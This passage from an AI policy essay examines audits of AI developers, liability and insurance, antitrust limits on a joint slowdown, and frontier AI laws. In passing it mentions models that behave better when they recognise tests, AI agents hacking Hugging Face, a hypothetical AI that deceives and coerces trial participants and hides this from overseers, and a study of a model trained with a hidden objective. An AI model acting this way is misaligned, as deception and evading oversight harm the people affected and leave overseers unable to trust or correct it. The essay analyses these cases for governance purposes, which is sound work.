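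Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks all four choices are good, but he concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the assessments as supporting its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those commitments are much weaker than Altman's pledge, so the Accord gives OpenAI an easier promise to keep. A weak common standard can do the same for any company that has promised more.

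Both companies' arrangements were less than two months old at the start of December, so it was too early to tell whether they would change a decision. OpenAI has already patched weaknesses that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, found in its monitoring. A harder test would be a finding that a company could fix only by delaying a profitable model.

### Turning audits into law

Promises of access can be withdrawn, which is one reason for state legislators to act. Illinois's SB 315 centers on requiring outside audits of the largest developers. That would close the most obvious gap in the Accord, but Gujarat's audits were compulsory too. A factory that failed to submit one risked closure, and most complied by buying a report that regulators, auditors and factories all considered unreliable. Requiring an audit does little if the developer can choose a lenient auditor.

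California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would help exclude obvious frauds. But Gujarat already licensed its auditors and could disqualify them, and this had little effect until somebody began to re-measure their work.

California's SB 813, from the same year, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. An early version gave certified developers some protection against lawsuits. That protection would give companies a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but also a reason to choose the certifier with the lowest standards. The state could counter this by re-examining a random sample of certified systems and withdrawing approval from certifiers that had missed serious problems.

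### What an AI auditor cannot yet measure

In the Gujarat trial, the limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second engineer could check an auditor's reading by sampling the same chimney ten days later. No comparable limit exists for a model's tendency to deceive its developers, and experts disagree about how to measure that tendency. Paying AI auditors for accuracy is difficult because often nobody knows which auditor was right.

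Repeating a test may not reveal an error, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Two evaluators could then agree and both be wrong. A simpler version of this problem arose in Gujarat, where auditors arranged their visits in advance and a factory could run its cleaning equipment just for the day. The engineers therefore came unannounced. For AI, the closest equivalent to an unannounced visit may be studying records of a model's ordinary work inside the company, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI.

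Auditors can already check other things, such as whether a company ran the tests it claims, whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and how it responded to warnings. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on such procedures as on the model itself. It adds that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. Auditing these procedures is more like inspecting nuclear facilities than measuring pollution, and it requires people who know what good practice looks like.

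Few such people work outside the AI companies. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms to assign at random, while METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Random assignment among three or four organisations would offer less protection. An evaluator also needs months to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in markets where learning a client's affairs is costly.

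Regulators could still test the auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the person monitoring it notices. Marks and colleagues, at Anthropic and elsewhere, did something similar with AI in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts and read its answers, failed. A regulator could use such exercises to decide who is competent to audit and how much access auditors need, although the exercises test only for flaws that somebody already knows how to create.

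## Liability and insurance

An auditor can report a danger, but the company still decides whether avoiding it is worth the money. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm done to others, gives the company a stronger financial reason to avoid it. The company in the earlier example skipped a worthwhile safety test because most of the damage would fall on others. If it expected to pay for all of the damage, it would run the test out of self-interest, without an official having to know which test to demand.

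American courts handle most such claims under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Under negligence, injured people win only if they show that the company failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability the company pays however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* illustrates strict liability with a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ordinary negligence is so far the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

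If a developer takes every known precaution and its model still does $1 billion of damage, the developer owes nothing under negligence and $1 billion under strict liability. Only strict liability therefore gives it a reason to invent better precautions or wait until somebody else does. Weil thinks this matters a great deal for AI, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

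Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, because developers don't receive all the benefits of the models they release. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the attacks but get no credit for those the defenders prevented, so it might withhold a model that did more good than harm. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits directly than excuse developers from paying for the harm.

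### Harms larger than the developer

Neither rule works properly when the damage exceeds what the company owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how people behave when they could not pay a court's judgment in full. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 billion. But a developer worth $1 trillion can lose only $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. Once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the developer, its loss would be no greater if the harm were ten times larger.

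When a developer stands to lose less than the harm an accident would cause, negligence can give it a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does. Suppose a precaution costs $8 billion and halves the chance of an accident, which saves society an expected $50 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the developer's expected liability from $10 billion to $5 billion, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer skips it. Under negligence, if courts accept the precaution as reasonable care, taking it removes the whole $10 billion, so the developer pays for it. If the precaution cost $12 billion, the developer would skip it under either rule.

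Negligence therefore gives a stronger incentive than strict liability in this example, provided the developer knows what precautions a court will accept. The ranking is not settled in general. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can lead to more care than negligence when precautions cost money, whereas Shavell's model treats precautions as effort.

A developer would pay no damages for a disaster that destroyed the courts, so if damages were its only concern, it would prefer such a disaster to one that bankrupted it. Its managers would presumably also care about their own survival, but as the race models showed, fear of a shared catastrophe does little to slow a developer that expects a rival to cause it anyway.

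### Charging for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes collecting damages for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would award punitive damages for that risk, on top of compensation for the victims' losses.

In one hypothetical case, an AI system recruits people for a risky drug trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives another $20 million.

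The calculation works only if a deployment that risky reliably leads to a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for each $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference. The award must grow as near misses become rarer, until it too is more than the company can pay. Weil concedes that his scheme fails if developers expect few near misses.

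OpenAI's agents have already hacked Hugging Face. The harm was small enough for OpenAI to pay for, and a jury could have considered how much worse it might have been. But a jury would hear the case only if somebody sued, and two technology companies may prefer to settle privately.

Courts would also have to change the law. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and are wary of awards that are a large multiple of the victims' losses, which in Weil's example is 200. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. It could also set the rule before the first case.

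Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that juries could estimate such risks consistently, and expects developers to see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research. If a jury put the risk at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award in Weil's example would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators must also estimate the danger, at least implicitly, and must do so before a failure has shown how the system goes wrong.

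A harder objection is that developers might learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without making large ones less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal with replies to readers. He would tie the award to how far the precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. That is sensible in principle, but the jury would have to make a second estimate at least as difficult as the first.

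Liability also does not cover the harm a developer causes by making its rivals hurry. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that injures people. No court would hold Meta responsible. This pressure to hurry is central to models of the AI race, so even a perfect liability rule would leave part of the externality uncorrected.

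### When insurance makes companies careful

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with the amount of coverage rising with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer could deploy a system only after persuading an insurer to cover it at an affordable price, or its investors to put up enough capital to cover the risk. Deployment would then need the agreement of somebody who would lose money in a disaster and gain little from winning the race.

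A company has no reason to insure against a harm it would never have to pay for, so insurance requires liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) therefore objected, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, to the suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear their costs.

The effect of compulsory insurance also depends on what the insurer can observe. In Shavell's model, compulsory full cover leads companies to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly. If insurers can't, companies take no care, because the insurer pays for any accident and the premium is the same however careful they are. His example is an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. An insurer can check whether the plant has a safety device, but it may not know how well the operators are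 trained. Without insurance, the utility would have its own $200 million at risk, and so some reason to train them well.

An AI insurer could check fairly easily whether a developer ran certain tests or restricted access to its weights, but it would struggle to tell whether researchers had looked hard for signs of deception in its models. Embedded evaluators could supply some of this information, so compulsory insurance would probably work better alongside them than as a replacement for them.

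Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that compulsory insurance keeps companies that cannot afford it out of the market. This is usually a drawback, but in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' race model, fewer competitors led to more spending on safety. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability for AI businesses could raise the cost of insuring against injury enough to hurt the consumers it is meant to protect.

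No private insurer could cover $10 trillion either. Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on its risk. Like the bonds Tan suggested, the fee would be due before any accident. Trout would spend some of the proceeds on safety research.

Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks in a regular survey. Each would also predict how the others would answer, and the scheme would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than people had predicted. Under certain assumptions, each expert can then expect to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as enough others do. Developers would still gain from understating the risks, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee.

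Honest experts can still disagree widely about the risk. A 1% chance of $10 trillion in harm implies a fee of $100 billion, which is more than a year of Anthropic's sales at its recent rate and would stop most training runs. A 0.01% chance implies a fee of $1 billion, which would stop very few.

### What liability did to medical devices

Critics of liability usually complain that it discourages innovation. The best evidence on this question comes from medical devices, which Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have studied in three ways.

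Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, compared American states with and without caps on what patients could win from doctors for pain and suffering. Between 1985 and 2005, patents for medical instruments fell by about 14% in states with caps relative to states without them. If liability discouraged innovation, the caps should have increased patenting. Doctors who feared lawsuits had been buying devices that made treatment safer, and the caps weakened that demand. The fall was largest in fields where patients sue often, such as surgery, and negligible in fields such as dentistry. The caps had no clear effect on either the most or the least valuable inventions.

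A second study, Galasso and Luo's *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), found the opposite. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Fearing similar lawsuits, other suppliers stopped selling materials to implant makers of all kinds. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, leaving out the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices. Congress exempted material suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

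DuPont itself kept innovating because implants were a tiny part of its business. A frontier developer also supplies one product to many industries, and it might likewise refuse to serve hospitals or small firms whose accidents could get it sued. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen. But a developer that earns most of its money from its models cannot abandon them as DuPont could abandon implants, and it has far more control over their safety than DuPont had over the safety of implants.

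The third study examines the situation closest to a lawsuit against an AI developer. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a major group of lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to launch new products in the category concerned. Its launches in other categories did not fall, its patenting did not slow, and launches in the affected category recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

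The studies suggest that liability shifts innovation towards safety when it falls on people who can make a product safer, but can stifle innovation when it falls on a supplier with little at stake. The harms studied were all injuries to identifiable patients, whom the companies could usually afford to compensate, so the studies provide little evidence about whether liability would deter catastrophes.

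### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear power offers a precedent for harms too large to insure. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American reactor operators can owe after an accident and requires them to insure up to that limit. Each operator buys private cover, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor. In 2024 the private cover and the contributions together came to about $16 billion. Victims of a larger accident would depend on Congress for the rest.

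The liability limit subsidizes reactor operators, because they don't pay to insure losses above it. The subsidy is hard to estimate because it depends on the chance of accidents that have hardly ever happened. For an accident with $100 billion in losses above the limit, the implied subsidy is $10 million per reactor per year if each reactor's annual chance of such an accident is one in 10,000, and $100,000 if it is one in a million. Published estimates also vary widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990, and the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008.

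People also disagree about whether the limit makes plants less safe. It should weaken operators' incentive to prevent the worst accidents, and Trout notes that the government's indemnity fees were proportional to a plant's maximum power, so they did not reward careful operation. But a serious accident also destroys an expensive plant, and operators share the bill, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. This helps explain why they accept inspection by their own institute. Strict federal regulation covers the same plants, so their safety record can't show what the liability limit did by itself.

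In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout concludes from the nuclear industry's experience that clear responsibility and compulsory insurance can direct money towards measuring risk and designing safer systems. Weil rejects the limit on nuclear operators' liability as a model for AI. He argues that society can reasonably relieve operators of extreme losses because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but that these losses are what AI developers most need to worry about.

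### AI in the courts and the insurance market

The lawsuits AI developers have faced so far are about harm to individuals. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a case over a teenager's death to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases. The family of Adam Raine, another teenager, is suing OpenAI over his suicide. According to Ramakrishnan, the family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model a day before Google's. Several later complaints contain similar claims.

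These are allegations, but they show how a lawsuit can make haste expensive for a company. A jury may award higher damages against a company that ignored its own safety staff, and lawyers can demand the internal documents that would prove it. A settlement before trial usually keeps those documents private.

The threat of liability can also discourage a company from investigating risks. If its researchers write a memo about a new danger, a future plaintiff can use the memo to show that managers knew about it. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the worst features of liability for AI, because society depends on developers to discover the risks. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to make sure that companies investigate.

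Plaintiffs' main difficulty is proof. An outsider can rarely tell which decision in training made a model misbehave, and a victim of a cyberattack may not know which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model does something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging suicide, a jury should be allowed to infer negligence from that alone. This would help victims prove breach of duty, but they would still have to show that the model caused the harm. Treating models as products would also help some victims, but product liability may not cover a system that a company uses only internally, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

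Legislators have mostly widened liability for harms already reported in the news. California barred developers from arguing in their defence that an AI system acted autonomously, and gave people injured by companion chatbots a right to sue. Bills in Michigan and Florida proposed similar rights for children, and the federal AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let people sue developers under rules like those for defective products. The RISE Act, introduced in the US Senate the same year, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they publish technical details of their models.

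Many insurers have limited their exposure to AI. They can absorb one large loss, but a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, which is 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss. One of the newspaper's sources said the cover was much smaller.

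Some newer insurers assess safety before offering cover. Armilla, which sells policies backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, assesses a model and pays out if its performance later deteriorates. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company audits AI agents against its own standard. Both mainly serve businesses that sell or use AI products, where errors are frequent and small enough to price. Weil's proposal depends on a frontier developer paying a lower premium if it tests longer or halts a training run, and these policies don't show that it would.

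## Agreements among competitors to slow down

Liability does little to reduce the pressure developers put on one another to hurry, but an agreement to slow down together could relieve it. In 2026, several developers publicly discussed such an agreement.

### From an open letter to a three-step plan

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary, the signatories argued that companies might be close to automating AI research and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

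The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, though some news reports presented the letter as a demand for one. OpenAI backed it in a statement that placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei argued that it was time for a slowdown. He thought one would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment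 could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Coordination among companies would include common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The law firm Holland & Knight describes one version of this as a checkpoint. If a model can exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate, its developer must complete specified alignment checks before releasing it or using it to build a successor. Companies could instead limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI improve AI. Amodei concedes that limits on such inputs may be "gameable", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. For example, a company with fixed computing power could find a more efficient way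 to train.

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to bring in embedded evaluators. Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied "Dario is right", but he later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not restrict the models that companies run internally, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one of those. Miller (2026) describes Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as endorsing "variations" of the proposal, so they may still differ widely on who should slow down and by how much.

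Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that developers already have reason to fix unsafe products. His argument is more plausible for faults that customers notice than for dangers to everyone else, as the case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggested.

When Amodei reviewed progress on 30 November, he could cite embedded evaluators, the White House Accord and a planned incident hotline with China. None of these measures restricts how fast anyone trains a model, and the joint limits were still a proposal.

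### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, "per se", meaning without hearing any justification. A joint pause looks like an agreement to restrict output.

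Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that safety may be a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, which fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

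A restriction is easier to defend if it is "ancillary", that is, subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. Suppose three developers pool unreleased models for safety tests and agree not to release any of them until the tests end. A court might treat the delay as part of the testing and apply the rule of reason. If the three only agree to train nothing for six months, the delay serves no larger project.

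The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and if a venture notifies the government, its members are liable only for actual damages rather than the usual triple. But the Act generally doesn't cover promises that restrict members' research outside the venture, such as a cap on each company's own training runs.

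The legal risk also depends on how binding the pause is. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer pause work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers pause work on similar models until the problem is solved. Felstead sees little antitrust risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but then none can count on the others to do so. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is more defensible than a direct agreement, although one company's failed test still delays another's product. A formal agreement gives the companies the most assurance but carries the most legal risk, because the notices, checks and penalties that would make their promises believable are also the evidence a plaintiff would need.

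### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and claim that an agreed slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

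The damages could be large. If a court found that a slowdown had cost 50 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the total would be $600 million, which the law would triple to $1.8 billion.

The plaintiffs would first have to prove that an agreement existed. Companies may lawfully hold the same opinion, announce it and slow down separately. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The companies could answer that Amodei asked for a waiver because they had not yet agreed on any limits, and that they kept releasing models all autumn. In late September the case was still at the complaint stage, so no court had weighed these arguments.

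The waiver Amodei wanted might not have prevented the lawsuit. He asked the government to permit "certain kinds of safety conversations", but an agency can only promise not to bring a case itself. Mondaq explains that it cannot create an exemption Congress has not passed, and private plaintiffs can sue even if the agency does not.

Current and former officials showed little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, said that existing laws cover dangerous products and contain no exception for AI. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any frontier company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held the post under Biden,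 said that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

These officials served presidents of both parties, so the scepticism is not simply partisan. But Kanter's reassurance applies most clearly to work such as sharing information about threats. It doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop AI, as a pacing agreement requires.

### Collective action or cartel

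Supporters of a joint limit see the race as a collective-action problem, like the first of the two-firm tables. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described it the same way. Past appeals to individual companies support this view. Felstead notes that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but no company paused.

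However, a price-fixing cartel has the same structure as an agreement to slow down. Two petrol stations can both earn more by keeping prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. The firms' payoffs alone aren't enough to distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel, because they leave out the effects on everyone else. Suppose a joint delay is worth 4 to the developers, customers lose 10 by getting better models later, and the public avoids 3 of expected damage. The delay then does more harm than good. If the customers' loss and the public's benefit were swapped, the delay would be well worth having.

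Nobody can measure those quantities well, and critics doubt that the companies would weigh them fairly. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that the commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei proposed to slow the race. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive safety rules would favour established companies over newcomers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

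According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, accused Anthropic after the November essay of lobbying for rules that would cover any model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. A start-up that adapted an openly available model above the threshold might have to meet the same requirements as Anthropic. Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself.

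Sacks's account of Anthropic's lobbying comes from an opponent, but the threshold is a better test of the cartel objection than guesses about Amodei's motives. A rule aimed at the race between frontier developers could start near 10²⁷. A much lower threshold needs a separate justification, such as evidence that smaller models can also do serious damage.

The timing of Amodei's essays is weaker evidence, because critics could find a selfish motive whether Anthropic's lead was secure or shrinking. Karpf was suspicious because Anthropic was ahead, and OhmyNews because Google was catching up. Support from Altman and Musk also counts somewhat against the idea that the plan mainly protects Anthropic's lead, since a freeze would leave their companies behind. Their support doesn't address the worry about newcomers, because all three companies are established.

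### Carmakers that agreed not to do better

Cooperation can also suppress safety. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, which helps turn harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue makes the exhaust cleaner but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust between 2009 and 2014. At regular technical meetings, they agreed on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, the fluid used in the cleaning, and on how far a car should travel between refills. Each company therefore knew that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the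 cartel.

The carmakers had removed the risk that one of them would sell a cleaner car and force the others to match it, though they had not fixed prices. This resembles Tsoy's model, in which companies that collude spend less on safety than companies that compete. As early as 1969, American carmakers settled a Justice Department lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls.

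AI companies could unintentionally reduce testing by agreeing on how long it should last, for example at the regular meetings planned under the White House Accord. If they settle on six weeks, a company that would have tested for ten may stop at six because it no longer fears that a rival will advertise a more thorough process. An agreement to test for *at least* six weeks would be less likely to have this effect, provided each company remained free to test for longer and to tell customers about it.

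The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation, including their work on a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks and on quality standards for the fluid. AI companies could similarly develop shared tests while still competing to do well on them.

### Routes to a lawful agreement

There are several ways to let developers cooperate, and they differ in whether they can reach the pace of development itself.

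| Route | What it could cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on sharing information | Security flaws, incidents, misuse and defences | Does not cover agreements on speed |
| Business-review letter | One defined plan that the Justice Department says it does not intend to challenge | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
| Statutory safe harbour | Whatever cooperation Congress chooses to protect | Can shelter a cartel if the law is too broad |
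| Limit set by the government | The pace of every developer under the law | Needs legislation and a regulator able to check compliance |

Sharing information has a clear precedent. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department announced that companies could usually exchange technical details of cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns, as long as they did not share information such as prices and output. The Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance in September. Such exchanges would help AI developers learn from one another's accidents, but they would do little to slow a company that already knows the danger and is hurrying because its rivals are.

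Lawfare suggests that the antitrust agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Felstead would like guidance on when a pause might also qualify for that treatment. A business-review letter could give companies more certainty about a particular plan, and courts may find the agency's view persuasive. Neither guidance nor a letter would have the force of a statute, so a cautious company lawyer might still advise against a binding pause.

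A safe harbour passed by Congress could protect companies from private lawsuits as well. Congress could avoid repeating the carmakers' case by protecting only agreements that set a minimum level of safety, that outsiders can inspect and that expire unless renewed. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that antitrust policy can make room for cooperation on safety without giving up its core principles. But a safe harbour only permits companies to agree, so a developer that expects to win the race can still refuse.

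A limit set by the government would bind that developer too. Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring, but also the least likely in the near term. Amodei now favours legislation. His November outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If the law imposed this wait on every American developer, they would not need to negotiate its length with one another. They could still lobby Congress to shorten it, or to set the threshold where it would hurt their competitors most.

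## Laws that bind every developer, and the politics around them

A law can require care even from a developer that would refuse a voluntary agreement. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices compulsory. For frontier developers, the main examples are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three require disclosure and some safety process, but none limits how fast a company may develop AI.

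### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe to document it, inform the firms that build on it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. The Act can limit conduct as well as require paperwork, because the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

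Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, under which they go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This could stop a dangerous project, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*) requires these companies to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The summaries cover a gap left by rules that apply only when a model is released. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on an internal model.

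The duty to comply makes a company's promise to halt legally binding. But the company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The duty also gives the company a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is harder to break.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if its behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it need not report a similar incident.

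New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of California's. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office that can write further rules, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. The violations Wiley Rein lists for the final law are missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow the company's own framework.

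| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Technical documents, training-data summary, serious incidents | Framework, model reports, incidents | Framework, model reports, incidents, major owners |
| Safety process | Test models and reduce systemic risks | Follow the company's own framework | Follow the company's own framework |
| Power to stop a release | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | None, beyond what the framework promises | None, beyond what the framework promises |
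| Limit on speed | None | None | None |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What the fines amount to

Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. At that rate, it took in revenue equal to SB 53's maximum fine every 16 minutes and New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation every 48 minutes. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, which would be $978 million, or 11 days of sales, if Anthropic's revenue were the same in the second half of the year. Its sales have grown since June, so the actual maximum based on 2026 revenue will be higher.

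A company that weighs only the money will break the law if it gains more than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In the example at the start, a company gained $50 million by skipping a safety test. If the law required that test, the EU fine of $978 million would deter the company if the chance of paying it were above about 5%. A single $1 million fine would not deter it even if the company were certain to pay it.

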